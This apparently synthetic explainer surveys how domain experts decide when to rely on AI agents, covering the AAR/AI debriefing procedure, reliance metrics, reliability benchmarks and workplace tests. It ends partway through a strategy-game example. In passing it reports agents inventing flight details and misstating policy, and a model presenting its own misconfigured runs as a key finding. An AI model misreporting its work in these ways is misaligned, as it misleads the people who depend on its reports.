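# Structured assessment of AI agents by domain experts: deciding whether and when to rely on a system

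## What is the expert being asked to decide?

In a structured assessment of an AI agent, a domain expert follows a fixed series of steps to decide how far to let the agent act for them. A domain expert is someone who knows a field, but not necessarily how AI works. An agent here is an AI system that makes a series of decisions or takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as flying an aircraft or rebooking an airline passenger. The best-studied procedure is After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI), which researchers at Oregon State University have developed since 2020 from the US Army's method of debriefing soldiers after training.

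Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, describe the expert's position through an imagined user called Pat. In one version, Pat is a test pilot who must work out when a human pilot should override the decisions of a new AI-powered aeroplane. In another, Pat cares for a grandparent from a distance and must decide when to follow an AI system's advice about the grandparent's immediate needs. Suppose the maker can show that this system is right 97 times in 100. That average would help someone buying a thousand systems, but Pat is responsible for one grandparent and can't tell from it whether the advice given this afternoon is wrong.

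### Reliance and trust

Relying on an agent means letting its decision stand rather than overriding it. An observer can record which of these a person does, whereas trust is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the same distinction in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, and conclude that ratings of trust do not show whether people rely on a system well. This is partly because people rely on systems for reasons that have little to do with trust. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, mention saving time and reducing workload. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained that AI was terrible at mathematics but relied on it anyway because nobody else was available at two in the morning.

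People's stated trust in an AI is only loosely related to how often they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust questionnaire correlated with how often participants followed the AI's advice at r = 0.425, so they accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), undergraduates discussed five reasoning questions with a chatbot and learned the correct answer after each one. For one group, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer on each of the first four questions. These students rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet they took its side on the fifth question 61% of the time, compared with about 40% expected from chance switching. Each student felt very unsure about the fifth question, which made persuasion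 easy. When Jones and colleagues used questions that people had answered correctly and with great confidence, the figure fell to 21%. Knowing the subject seems to protect people, though the participants were not experts in any strict sense.

Pat needs to rely on the agent for the right decisions. Combining what the agent did with what the person did gives four outcomes. The names in brackets come from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026).

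| | The agent's decision is right | The agent's decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person relies on it** | Appropriate reliance (correct adherence) | Over-reliance (detrimental adherence) |
| **The person overrides it** | Under-reliance (detrimental overriding) | Appropriate reliance (corrective overriding) |

Appropriate reliance therefore covers two diagonal cells, and a person can miss it in two opposite ways. A statement such as "I trust this system" describes the top row as a whole, not how the person's decisions divide between the left and right columns.

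Suppose Pat and the agent disagree on 100 decisions, and the agent is right in 80 of them and Pat in the other 20. If Pat always defers to the agent, 80 decisions will be right. If Pat overrides 20 decisions at random, Pat will on average correct 4 of the agent's errors and reverse 16 of its good decisions, leaving 68 right, which is worse than never intervening. If Pat overrides exactly the 20 bad ones, all 100 will be right. In the last two cases, Pat relies on the agent equally often and might well report equal trust.

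Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, give this distinction a formal shape. They define a person's reliance level as

γ = Pr(a = y_AI | y_AI ≠ y_H),

where a is the final decision, y_AI the AI's recommendation and y_H what the person would have chosen alone. The condition after the bar restricts the measure to disagreements, since nobody can tell whether a person relied on advice that matched their own view. Guo and colleagues then compare the person's actual score, B, with two ideals. R is the score of a perfectly rational chooser who sees both recommendations and the facts of the case. R_m is the best score that such a chooser could reach while relying exactly as often as the person did. The gap R − R_m is the loss from relying too much or too little, and R_m − B is the loss from relying on the wrong cases. They divide both by Δ, the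 most that a rational chooser could gain over always following the better of the two parties.

In the example, Δ is 20, provided that the facts of each case are enough to show who is right. If Pat always defers to the system, Pat loses 20 decisions, all from relying on it too much. If Pat overrides it at random but relies on it at exactly the right rate, Pat still loses 32, all from failing to distinguish the cases where the system is right from those where it is wrong.

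The same thing happens with real people. Mishra and colleagues had 240 participants judge used-car prices with advice that combined an assessment of the photographs with an assessment of the specifications. Participants followed both good and bad advice more when they were told that the two assessments agreed, even though the experimenters had arranged for the advice to be right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed.

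### A verdict or a set of conditions

*After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) asks the assessor to judge "whether and under which circumstances to rely upon an AI agent". This takes more than a pass or a fail, because the assessor must also state the conditions for relying on the agent. For example, a test pilot might let the agent fly level in clear weather, watch it on approach and take over in a strong crosswind. If the pilot could only pass or fail the agent, they would have to either accept its crosswind landings or give up its competent level flight.

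Experienced photographers decide case by case whether to rely on a camera's automatic exposure. It is usually accurate but can err in snow, so they override it when they recognise such a scene. Fok and Weld (2023) use this example in *In Search of Verifiability* and contrast it with a policy based on the track record alone. If the AI has been right more often than the person, always deferring to it may be sensible, but the pair can then never do better than the AI by itself. To do better, the person has to use something about the present case or the kind of recommendation the AI has made. For example, a caregiver who knows that an alarm system rarely raises a false alarm can act on every alarm immediately and check only when no alarm has sounded.

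Experts also have to decide when to rely on an agent before they know the result, which the four-cell table does not take into account. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications with identical details and identical advice from the AI. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the table, the bank was right to rely on the advice in one case and wrong in the other, although no one could have told the two apart beforehand. Fok and Weld prefer to call reliance appropriate when the person could *expect* the AI to do better than they would themselves. The table is still the natural way to score an experiment afterwards. But a reliance rule (a statement of the conditions under which the agent may act alone, must be checked or should not be used) has to be based on expected performance, so experts need to judge their own ability as well as the agent's.

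### Failures and the faults beneath them

The camera example also shows where such conditions come from. A simple light meter sets the exposure as if every scene were mid-grey on average, so a field of snow comes out dull and dark. The grey snow is a *failure*, a visibly inadequate result, and the assumption about average brightness is the *fault*, the flawed reasoning that caused it. A photographer who has noticed only the failure knows to be careful with snow, but one who understands the fault can also predict that white sand will come out too dark and a black cat on a dark sofa too light, without having photographed either.

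Khanna and colleagues borrow the terms "failure" and "fault" from software engineering. They define a failure as a decision by the agent that a knowledgeable user can see and judges inadequate, even if the agent later recovers from it. A fault, or bug, is erroneous reasoning by the agent that may, but need not, lead to a failure. The light meter's assumption applies to every picture, but most pictures look fine because most scenes are of middling brightness. An agent can likewise be right for a bad reason, and someone who looks only at results will count each such success as evidence that the next decision will be good.

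In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,136 runs in which coding agents built on language models had produced a software fix that passed its tests. They classed 10.7% as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent had, for example, retried blindly, undone its own progress or skipped checking its work. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight underlying models, all since superseded, and would be larger with a stricter cut-off on the quality score used to class the runs. Sahoo and colleagues argue that agents which succeed by trial and error may behave unpredictably when tests are expensive or actions irreversible. That is plausible, but their figures do not test it.

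Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, studied customer-service agents for a simulated airline and shop. Depending on the model, between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark recorded as successes contained at least one breach of procedure, such as misstating the company's policy or inventing flight details. An AI judge identified the breaches, and the researchers upheld about 94% of the 131 flagged airline cases after checking them all by hand. The count treats minor and serious breaches alike, so the 78% is not a rate of serious failures. Still, a supervisor who saw only that the booking was correct would learn very little about what the agent would tell the next customer.

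An expert who finds a fault in a system still has to decide whether to accept its current recommendation. Fok and Weld point out that a recommendation can be correct even when the explanation for it is wrong, and a person who rejects it for that reason has under-relied. Knowing about faults is mainly useful for future decisions, which are the ones a reliance rule governs.

### The missing answer key

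Pat usually cannot look up whether an agent was right or wrong, although the discussion so far has used those words as if somebody could. Khanna and colleagues give two reasons. Only Pat knows how this aeroplane or this grandparent behaves in the setting where events took place, and several different responses might all have turned out well. If the grandparent has not eaten lunch by two o'clock, an agent may recommend an immediate call, but Pat may know that lunch is always late on Sundays. Calling, asking a neighbour to knock and waiting an hour could all be reasonable, and an outsider with a marking scheme would have trouble ranking them. The definition of a failure therefore refers to the user's own standard of what is good enough.

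The problem persists even where people have written an answer key. Cao and colleagues found that some tasks in the customer-service benchmark left out legitimate ways of serving the customer. The problem is worse for life choices and ethical judgements, where Ibrahim and colleagues note that no clear benchmark exists and over-reliance on a language model becomes harder to detect.

Without an answer key, experts can easily fall back on asking whether the agent did what they would have done. This is a weak check because agreeing with an AI's conclusion can reduce scrutiny of its reasoning, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports from earlier research. Experience alone may not help much either. When Jones and colleagues stopped telling participants the correct answers, it became clear that participants had not learned which chatbot to follow. A chatbot that had been wrong every time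 persuaded them in 48% of final conversations, and one that had been right every time persuaded them in 38%.

Looking for faults partly solves this problem, because some faults are clear whatever one thinks of the decision. In the strategy game that the Oregon State researchers used, the agent sometimes predicted that the health of a player's base would rise over time, which cannot happen in the game. A player who knows the game can recognise that error without knowing the best move. Domain experts have a lot of this kind of knowledge, but research on reliance has seldom drawn on it. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay users or crowd workers, so the findings may not fully apply to a pilot or a nurse.

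### Why follow fixed steps?

Dodge and colleagues argue that people left to assess an agent on their own will do so in ad hoc ways, and may reach widely different judgements of the same agent only because they went about it differently. For example, two careful test pilots might each spend an hour on the same aeroplane, and one might approve it after watching twenty smooth landings while the other refuses it after studying a single odd manoeuvre in turbulence. An airline that received both reports could not tell whether the pilots disagreed about the aeroplane or had just looked at different parts of its behaviour.

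In many studies, Khanna and colleagues note, people struggle to understand an AI system even when they have explanations of its reasoning. One possible cause is that users who get only an explanation must both understand the agent and invent a method for doing so. A procedure such as the seven-step AAR/AI supplies that method, so users answer the same questions in the same order for each decision they review.

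Both arguments are reasons to design a procedure, but neither shows that a particular procedure works. Consistency also has a drawback. If the steps have every assessor examine the same decisions, and those decisions don't reveal a fault, all of the assessors will miss it and their agreement will seem to confirm their assessment.

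## What can tests of the system tell the expert, and what can they not?

An assessment by a domain expert rests on one person's judgement of a limited number of decisions, even if its steps are well designed. In system-centred testing, testers measure how the agent behaves, usually by computer and over many cases, without asking a user to judge when to rely on it. The most common tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a method for marking each result right or wrong. In the simplest version, the agent attempts every task once and receives a single score.

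When Dodge and colleagues introduced AAR/AI, they contrasted it with this kind of testing, using DeepTest as their example. DeepTest borrows an idea from software engineering, where programmers measure how much of a program's code their tests run, because a fault in code that never runs won't show up. DeepTest similarly alters a neural network's inputs, much as one might add fog to a photograph of a road, to activate more of the network's artificial neurons and expose errors. Dodge and colleagues objected that such methods expose problems without giving an assessor the means to determine appropriate use. For example, foggy pictures that a network misread would help an engineer repair it, but a driver would still not know when to take the wheel.

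That was in 2021. Testers have since begun to measure several things that matter a good deal to a user.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where a failure can be catastrophic. They divide an agent's reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, with twelve measures in all. (Reliability is a property of the agent, whereas reliance is something a person does.)

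*Consistency* means behaving the same way when a task is repeated. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. If the agent succeeds in a share p of the runs, the task scores (2p − 1)². The agent's outcome consistency is the average score over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times in five.

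Suppose two agents, A and B, each succeed in 60% of runs. Agent A always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 40, so its consistency is 1. Agent B solves every task three times in five, so its consistency is 0.04. A user can learn which tasks to keep away from A, but can't avoid B's failures this way because B is equally likely to fail on any task. Rabanser and colleagues also compare an agent's actions, running time and cost from run to run.

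*Robustness* is the agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. The researchers altered conditions by making tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, changing the format of data and rewording instructions. If an agent's accuracy fell from 80% to 72% when customers wrote "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", its robustness would be 0.9.

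*Predictability* concerns the agent's confidence, which the researchers asked it to state after each task. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it gets about 80% of tasks right when it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the probability that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. In the version used here, it is 1 minus the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

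*Safety* measures how often the agent breaks a rule, such as a ban on unauthorised changes to a booking, and how much harm results. The score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a breach and its average severity. An agent that behaved perfectly 99% of the time and did the worst kind of harm in the remaining 1% would still score 0.99. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall average and consider any decline in it separately.

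The researchers applied the measures to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its airline tasks. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

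The details are more useful to an expert than the overall trend. Every model was inconsistent, often failing a task it had solved on another run, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Most models still performed well when tools broke or data formats changed, but many did worse when only the wording of the instruction changed. Calibration had improved noticeably. Discrimination had generally improved in customer service but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors. The lack of improvement on GAIA matters because a person who wants to override only the bad decisions needs to know which ones are doubtful.

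These results come from two benchmarks, with one way of turning the models into agents on each, and developers have since released stronger models. The measures will still be useful when these scores are out of date. Rabanser and colleagues suggest, for instance, that an organisation could require minimum levels of consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a trial into real use, with higher levels where no human reviews the output. They regard such scores as necessary but not sufficient for deployment.

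Testing of this kind also needs a correct answer key, because an agent that is confident and right will look overconfident if the key is wrong. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of them. Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set with the 26 sound tasks and found that most agents looked much better calibrated on the 26.

### A refund agent that is right 92% of the time

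Suppose a shop tests an agent that decides customers' refunds. The test uses 1,000 past cases for which experienced staff have determined the correct refund, and the agent gets 92% right.

| | Cases | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic orders | 800 | 776 | 24 | 97% |
| Cross-border orders | 200 | 144 | 56 | 72% |
| All orders | 1,000 | 920 | 80 | 92% |

The 92% is an average over two groups of customers with very different error rates. Cross-border orders make up a fifth of the cases and 70% of the errors, and a customer abroad is more than nine times as likely as a domestic one to get the wrong refund. A manager who has only the average must either use the agent for every order and accept the 56 cross-border errors, or not use it at all and give up 776 correct domestic decisions. The average also depends on the mix of orders. If the shop expanded abroad and half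 its refunds became cross-border, the share of correct decisions would fall to 84.5% without any change in the agent.

Reliability measures might not reveal the problem. If the agent made the same 56 cross-border errors on every run, its outcome consistency would be perfect. Its reported confidence could also mislead. If it reported 92% confidence in every refund, it would be perfectly calibrated over the whole test, with a Brier score of 0.926, but nobody could use its confidence to pick out a doubtful case. If it instead reported 97% for domestic orders and 72% for cross-border ones, its confidence would be much more useful, but the Brier score would rise only to 0.936. Discrimination would show the improvement much more clearly, rising from 0.5, which is no better than chance, to 0.77 (counting ties as half). Rabanser and colleagues report discrimination, but of the two measures only the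 Brier score enters their overall figure, so a buyer who looked only at that figure could easily miss the difference.

Testing can reveal this problem if the shop breaks the results down by destination, as the table does. With 200 cross-border cases, the margin of error on the 72% is about six percentage points either way, so chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 25 points.

But the tester has to know which conditions to separate. Refunds also differ by payment method, the age of the order, whether the item was a gift and whether the customer is returning all or part of the order. Ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 combinations, which is more than the number of cases in the test. With only 20 cases in a group, the margin of error would be around 20 percentage points. Software can search the groups for high error rates, but if it checks 100 groups that have no real problem at the usual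 5% significance level, about five will look bad by chance. It also can't group cases by a feature that nobody has recorded.

Someone who has handled refunds for years can help here. They know that cross-border orders involve exchange rates and import duty, so they would ask for that breakdown before seeing any results. They may suspect that the agent leaves the duty out of refunds. If so, "cross-border" only roughly identifies the affected orders, because those on which the customer paid no duty may be refunded correctly. If the shop's records don't show who paid the duty, the expert can ask the testers to add that information. In the terms used earlier, the expert is proposing a fault that might explain the failures counted in the table.

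Benchmark makers publish some breakdowns of their own. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* separates that number by subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. A company that used the overall index to choose a programming agent would have picked the weaker of the two at programming. Mathematics and software are obvious categories for an organisation that compares models, but a general index is unlikely to have a separate category for refunds on which the customer has paid import duty.

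### Marking by the standard of the workplace

Experts can also supply the standard by which testers mark the results. Epoch AI tried this with its own jobs in October 2026. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

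In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch scored the models' work against the requirements it would apply to a human employee, with 100% meaning that it was fine to automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65%. Hong and colleagues warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it.

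One of the errors shows what a knowledgeable marker can catch. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone checking only for a completed experiment with a clear conclusion might have passed the work.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on a test of six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on real tasks from Epoch. None met the standard for an employee, including the two ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A high rank on a general index therefore doesn't show that a model is good enough for a particular workplace.

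Epoch's results don't show much more than that. Epoch is one organisation with unusual work, and its October test covered only a handful of tasks, with one attempt at each. Agents vary so much from run to run that luck could have affected the results considerably. But Hong and colleagues give plausible reasons for a gap between agents' performance on benchmarks and at work. Benchmark makers favour tasks that are easy to mark, and often set the difficulty to distinguish new models from old ones rather than models from people. Developers also sometimes train their models for the benchmark.

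Epoch's exercise was itself a system-centred test, because nobody asked the staff to decide when to rely on a model. It was a better test for Epoch's purposes because people who knew the work had written the requirements. It could also support decisions about individual tasks, whereas an average of 65% does not show which tasks a model does well. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the exercise because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and the organisation now partly automates that step.

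Experts do not all apply the same standard, though. Dodge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 20 experienced players of the strategy game StarCraft II played against programs from AI competitions and ranked them. The players' evaluations differed from those used in the competitions and depended heavily on each player's skill. A shop that asks only one refund specialist for requirements may miss things that specialist overlooks.

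### What tests do better than people

Tests can reveal rare failures that a person reviewing cases would probably miss. Suppose the refund agent pays ten times the correct amount in one of every 1,000 cases. Someone who reviews 50 randomly chosen cases has about a 5% chance of seeing the error, while a test of 3,000 cases has a 95% chance of including it at least once. Testers can also create rare conditions on purpose. A reviewer might wait months to see the payment system time out halfway through a refund, but a tester can make this happen in every fifth case.

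Variation between runs is just as hard for a person to see. An assessor who watches the agent decide a difficult refund correctly can't tell whether it would do so five times out of five or only three, even if it explains the decision convincingly. Running the case several more times can reveal this variation, and a computer can easily do the repeats, which would be tedious by hand. Without them, an assessor may spend an hour trying to explain a difference between two decisions that was due only to chance.

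Tests are also far easier to repeat after the agent or its surroundings change. Developers update models, and companies change their databases and policies, so an assessment from the spring may no longer hold by the autumn. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating evaluations over time because an agent's reliability can decline without anyone noticing. An expert who had to start again after each update would soon run out of time or patience, and would remember many of the old cases.

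Suppose that an update raises the refund agent's accuracy on domestic orders from 97% to 99% and lowers it on cross-border orders from 72% to 64%. Out of 1,000 orders, it now gets 8 domestic and 72 cross-border ones wrong, so it is still right in 920. A shop that tracked only average accuracy would see no change. Once an expert has told the testers to count cross-border orders separately, a computer can find the decline the same night and repeat the check after every later update without the expert.

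## What steps does the expert go through?

The refund specialist in the last example knew from experience which orders to separate. With AAR/AI, an assessor applies that kind of knowledge to an unfamiliar agent, one decision at a time. The assessor says what the agent should do next, watches what it does, works out why, and then says whether they would let it make such decisions for them. A facilitator, who can be a person or software, asks the questions in a fixed order that comes from the US Army.

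### From Army training to AI

The Army devised the After-Action Review in the mid-1970s, mainly to give soldiers feedback after training exercises. As Dodge and colleagues describe it, a leader gathers data on the exercise and opens the session by restating its objectives. The leader then asks the group what happened, drawing out different points of view until everyone agrees on an account. The group discusses where it fell short, proposes remedies and finishes with a plan for future training.

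The review compares what the commander intended with what happened. Suppose a platoon planned to reach a bridge by dawn and arrived three hours late. The commander explains the plan, one squad reports that it was waiting for a signal, and another realises that it sent the signal on the wrong frequency. No soldier knew the whole story, so the platoon had to piece it together as a group.

Fire crews, transport services and hospitals later adapted the method. In 2013, Taylor Sawyer and Shad Deering published a version for medical staff who practise on simulated cases. Sawyer, Eppich and colleagues (2016), in *More Than One Way to Debrief*, list its seven phases, whose initials spell DEBRIEF: define the rules, explain the learning objectives, benchmark performance, review the expected actions, identify what happened, examine why, and formalise learning. Some other medical debriefings begin by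 asking people how they feel, so that they can vent. DEBRIEF omits this phase, on the view that medical professionals are used to stress and can discuss their performance objectively.

Mai, Khanna and colleagues based AAR/AI on DEBRIEF in *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”* (2020). They wanted a well-established method with a logical structure that people could use during a task as well as at the end. They dropped the benchmarking phase and split the last phase in two, so the assessor draws a conclusion from each decision and another from the whole session. Dropping the benchmark makes sense if nobody has an answer key for the agent's decisions, but it makes the assessment depend heavily on the assessor's own expectations.

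### How well debriefing works for people

The evidence that debriefing helps people is fairly good. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, combined 46 samples and found an average effect of d = 0.67, where d is the difference between the average scores with and without a debrief, divided by the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, an average team with a debrief would do better than about 75% of teams without one. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli call this an improvement of about 25%, which matches the rise from the 50th percentile to the 75th, not a 25% increase in scores. Without three unusually large results, the effect falls to 0.54.

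Keiser and Arthur (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)*, found a somewhat larger effect, d = 0.79, across 61 studies with 915 teams and 3,499 individuals. The Australian Catholic University (ACU) rates this analysis as lower quality because it did not examine how much results varied between studies and its checks for publication bias gave mixed results. Both analyses include studies that did not randomly assign people to groups.

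It is less clear that a debrief needs fixed steps. In Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's data, highly structured debriefs had an average effect of 0.69 and moderately structured ones 0.54, but only one study used an unstructured debrief. Keiser and Arthur found that more structure helped in the military and made little difference in healthcare. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child-welfare agencies, concludes from the same analysis that structure is not important, but this overlooks the military result.

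None of these figures shows that AAR/AI works. Soldiers review their own actions to do better next time, and researchers can measure the benefit by how well the soldiers perform afterwards. In AAR/AI, one person judges an agent that learns nothing from the session, so the test is whether the assessor now knows when to rely on it. A debrief could greatly improve a crew's teamwork without helping anyone spot a faulty autopilot.

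Tannenbaum and Cerasoli would not have counted AAR/AI as a debrief, because they excluded exercises whose main purpose was evaluation. They did so partly because people who expect to be judged become defensive and share less information. This may not matter here, since a game-playing agent has no reputation to protect. But the agent also can't join the discussion and explain its decisions, as a soldier could, so the assessor has to infer its reasons from its behaviour and from whatever explanation its designers provide.

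### Why explanations were not enough

The Oregon State researchers began by looking for the best kind of explanation. *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 124 people studied an agent that controlled a tank in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, the agent chose which quarter of the map to attack. One group saw no explanations. A second saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen the agent was attending to, a third saw bars showing the rewards it expected, and a fourth saw both. Participants predicted each move before seeing it, and at the end they described how they thought the agent worked.

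Only the group with both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than the group with none. The reward bars helped people predict the agent's next move more than the saliency maps did, but success varied widely from one decision to the next in every group. No group showed signs of improving with practice.

The researchers first wondered whether people struggled to form a coherent picture of the agent because it had no coherent model of its own. They built a new agent that predicts the consequences of its moves, and the results were encouraging. But they also came to think that inventing a way to assess the agent was using up participants' energy. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues now regard explaining an AI as a form of teaching, in which people need a sequence of tasks to work through as well as the material.

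The researchers say the idea came from watching 22 people use explanations of the new agent, but those people were already answering AAR/AI questions. That study therefore can't show how people manage without the steps, and the team later ran a controlled experiment to find out.

### The seven steps

The questions quoted below come from Mai and colleagues' study, in which 11 students assessed a game-playing agent. The assessor repeats steps 3 to 6, called the inner loop, for each decision or group of decisions under review.

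| Step | Question | Who answers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the rules | "How are we going to do this evaluation?" | Facilitator | Teach the assessor the task and the setting |
| 2. Explain the agent's objectives | What is the agent trying to achieve here? | Facilitator | Give the assessor an aim against which to judge the agent's decisions |
| 3. Say what should happen | "What do you think should happen in the next three rounds?" | Assessor | Record an expectation before the result is known |
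| 4. Say what happened | "Could you briefly explain what actually happened in these past three rounds?" | Assessor | Settle the facts before discussing causes |
| 5. Say why | "Why do you think the rounds happened the way they did?" Then, after seeing the agent's explanation, why did the agent act as it did? | Assessor | Look for the reasoning behind the result |
| 6. Formalise learning on this decision | "Would you allow the AI to make these decisions on your behalf?" What would you change? Would you allow it to make "this category of decisions"? | Assessor | Turn the observations into a judgement about reliance |
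| 7. Formalise learning overall | What went well, what went badly and what should be different next time? | Assessor | Draw conclusions from the whole session |

The expert considers the agent's objectives early because the same behaviour can look good or bad depending on the aim. For example, an agent that helps Pat care for a grandparent might recommend six telephone calls a day. This may seem sensible if the agent's objective is safety, but intrusive if it is independence.

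Step 3 departs furthest from the Army's method. A commander can say what was supposed to happen because the commander made the plan, but the assessor did not plan the agent's moves and can only say what they expect. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues assign this step to the facilitator in their outline, but in the studies the facilitator asked the question and the assessor answered it.

The word "should" in that question can mean either what the agent is likely to do or what its best move would be. The students mostly gave forecasts. The researchers classified 71 of 122 remarks as being about what could happen and only one as a judgement. The difference matters when an assessor correctly predicts a blunder, because the forecast is right but the agent's decision is still a failure. A facilitator could avoid the confusion by asking separately what the agent will do and what it ought to do.

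At step 6, the assessor answers a question about a whole category of decisions, not just the case in hand. A test pilot might be happy with one crosswind landing but still refuse to let the agent make crosswind landings in general. In their second study, Dodge and colleagues shortened this step to the question about changes. That saved time, but participants no longer said after each decision whether they would let the agent make it, which is the judgement the procedure is supposed to produce.

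At step 7, the students filled out a questionnaire that served partly to improve the method. They reported whether the questions had helped them and whether the agent's diagrams had enough detail. They also answered the question "Under what circumstances is the agent likely to make bad decisions?", and the answer to that is close to a rule for when to rely on the agent.

### Why the assessor guesses first

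The assessor predicts the agent's move before seeing it because people easily go along with a decision once the agent has made it. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues wanted people to second-guess the agent and think about the right action for themselves. Suppose a caregiver expects the agent to recommend a telephone call, but it recommends waiting. The caregiver now has a specific disagreement to investigate. If they had seen the recommendation first, waiting might have seemed reasonable, and they might never have thought about calling.

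The explanation comes late for a similar reason. At step 5, the assessor gives their own account of why things happened, then writes notes, and only then sees the agent's explanation. An assessor who saw the explanation first could answer the question by repeating it. Committing to a guess first lets them compare the two, and any difference means that they have misunderstood the agent or the situation, or that the agent's reasoning is faulty. In the second study, the software showed the explanation only after participants typed in a code from the researcher, so they couldn't look ahead.

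Research on learning gives some support to this order. Dodge and colleagues cite findings that students learn better when they explain worked examples to themselves than when they rely heavily on the examples. Some of their participants gave such explanations. One student suggested that the agent was building up its resources to buy its most powerful units.

But people can also become attached to a wrong guess. Another student felt certain that the agent was trying to destroy a particular enemy base, and several others seemed equally sure of its long-term plan. The agent looked only two rounds ahead, so the explanation could not have shown a long-term plan, and the agent may not have had one. The researchers did not test predicting first separately from the rest of the procedure, so its effect is unknown.

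### Index cards and the use of time

During step 5, the assessor writes down anything good, bad or interesting on an index card. Mai and colleagues took these three headings from professional computer game commentators, who had used them to analyse the StarCraft II program AlphaStar. "Interesting" is useful because the assessor can note an odd move without having to decide yet whether it was a mistake. The Army also uses cards, mostly to record personnel and their positions.

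The cards save assessors from having to remember every decision and make it easier to compare several people's assessments. Dodge and colleagues suggest that a developer could publish the cards with the system as a record of how people had checked it. One of the students liked being able to look back at earlier mistakes, another was confident of remembering them anyway, and a third found some of the material repetitive.

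Sawyer and Deering recommended spending 25% of a session on the introduction, 50% on the main discussion and 25% on the conclusions. Mai and colleagues came close to this, with about 30 minutes for the tutorial, 50 for the inner loop and 25 for the final questionnaire. Each pass through the loop could take up to five to seven minutes. Assessors therefore spent more than half of the session on things other than reviewing decisions, which would be a lot of time for a busy doctor or pilot. Assessing a second version of the agent should take the same person less time, since they will already know the rules and how to read the explanations.

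### One decision in Tug of War

The researchers tried out the steps on Tug of War, a game they built inside StarCraft II. Two AI players compete along two lanes, top and bottom. Each player has a base, called a Nexus, in each lane and wins by destroying either enemy Nexus. If every Nexus survives for 40 rounds, the player with the weakest one loses. In each round, a player receives 100 minerals, plus 75 for each pylon it owns (up to three), and can spend them on pylons or on buildings that produce fighting units. A building costs 50 minerals for Marines, 75 for Banelings and 200 for Immortals. Banelings do well against Marines, Marines against Immortals, and Immortals against Banelings. The players choose at the same time without seeing each other's choice, and each can build in only one lane per round. Every building then produces one unit per round, which advances on the enemy Nexus and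 attacks anything in its way. The players can't control units once they appear.

In Mai and colleagues' study, the students assessed a player called the Friendly AI. By round 22, the last decision in their game, it had many Banelings, with 5 buildings producing them in the top lane and 16 in the bottom.

The facilitator begins the pass at step 3 by asking what should happen next. One student predicted, "It's all downhill from here." At step 4, after watching the replay, the student reported that the Friendly AI had lost. At step 5, the student blamed the loss on the Friendly AI's decision to keep adding Banelings in the top lane. Banelings explode on contact, and the enemy had a wall of its own Banelings in front of its Marines, so the Friendly AI's Banelings were wasted on the wall.

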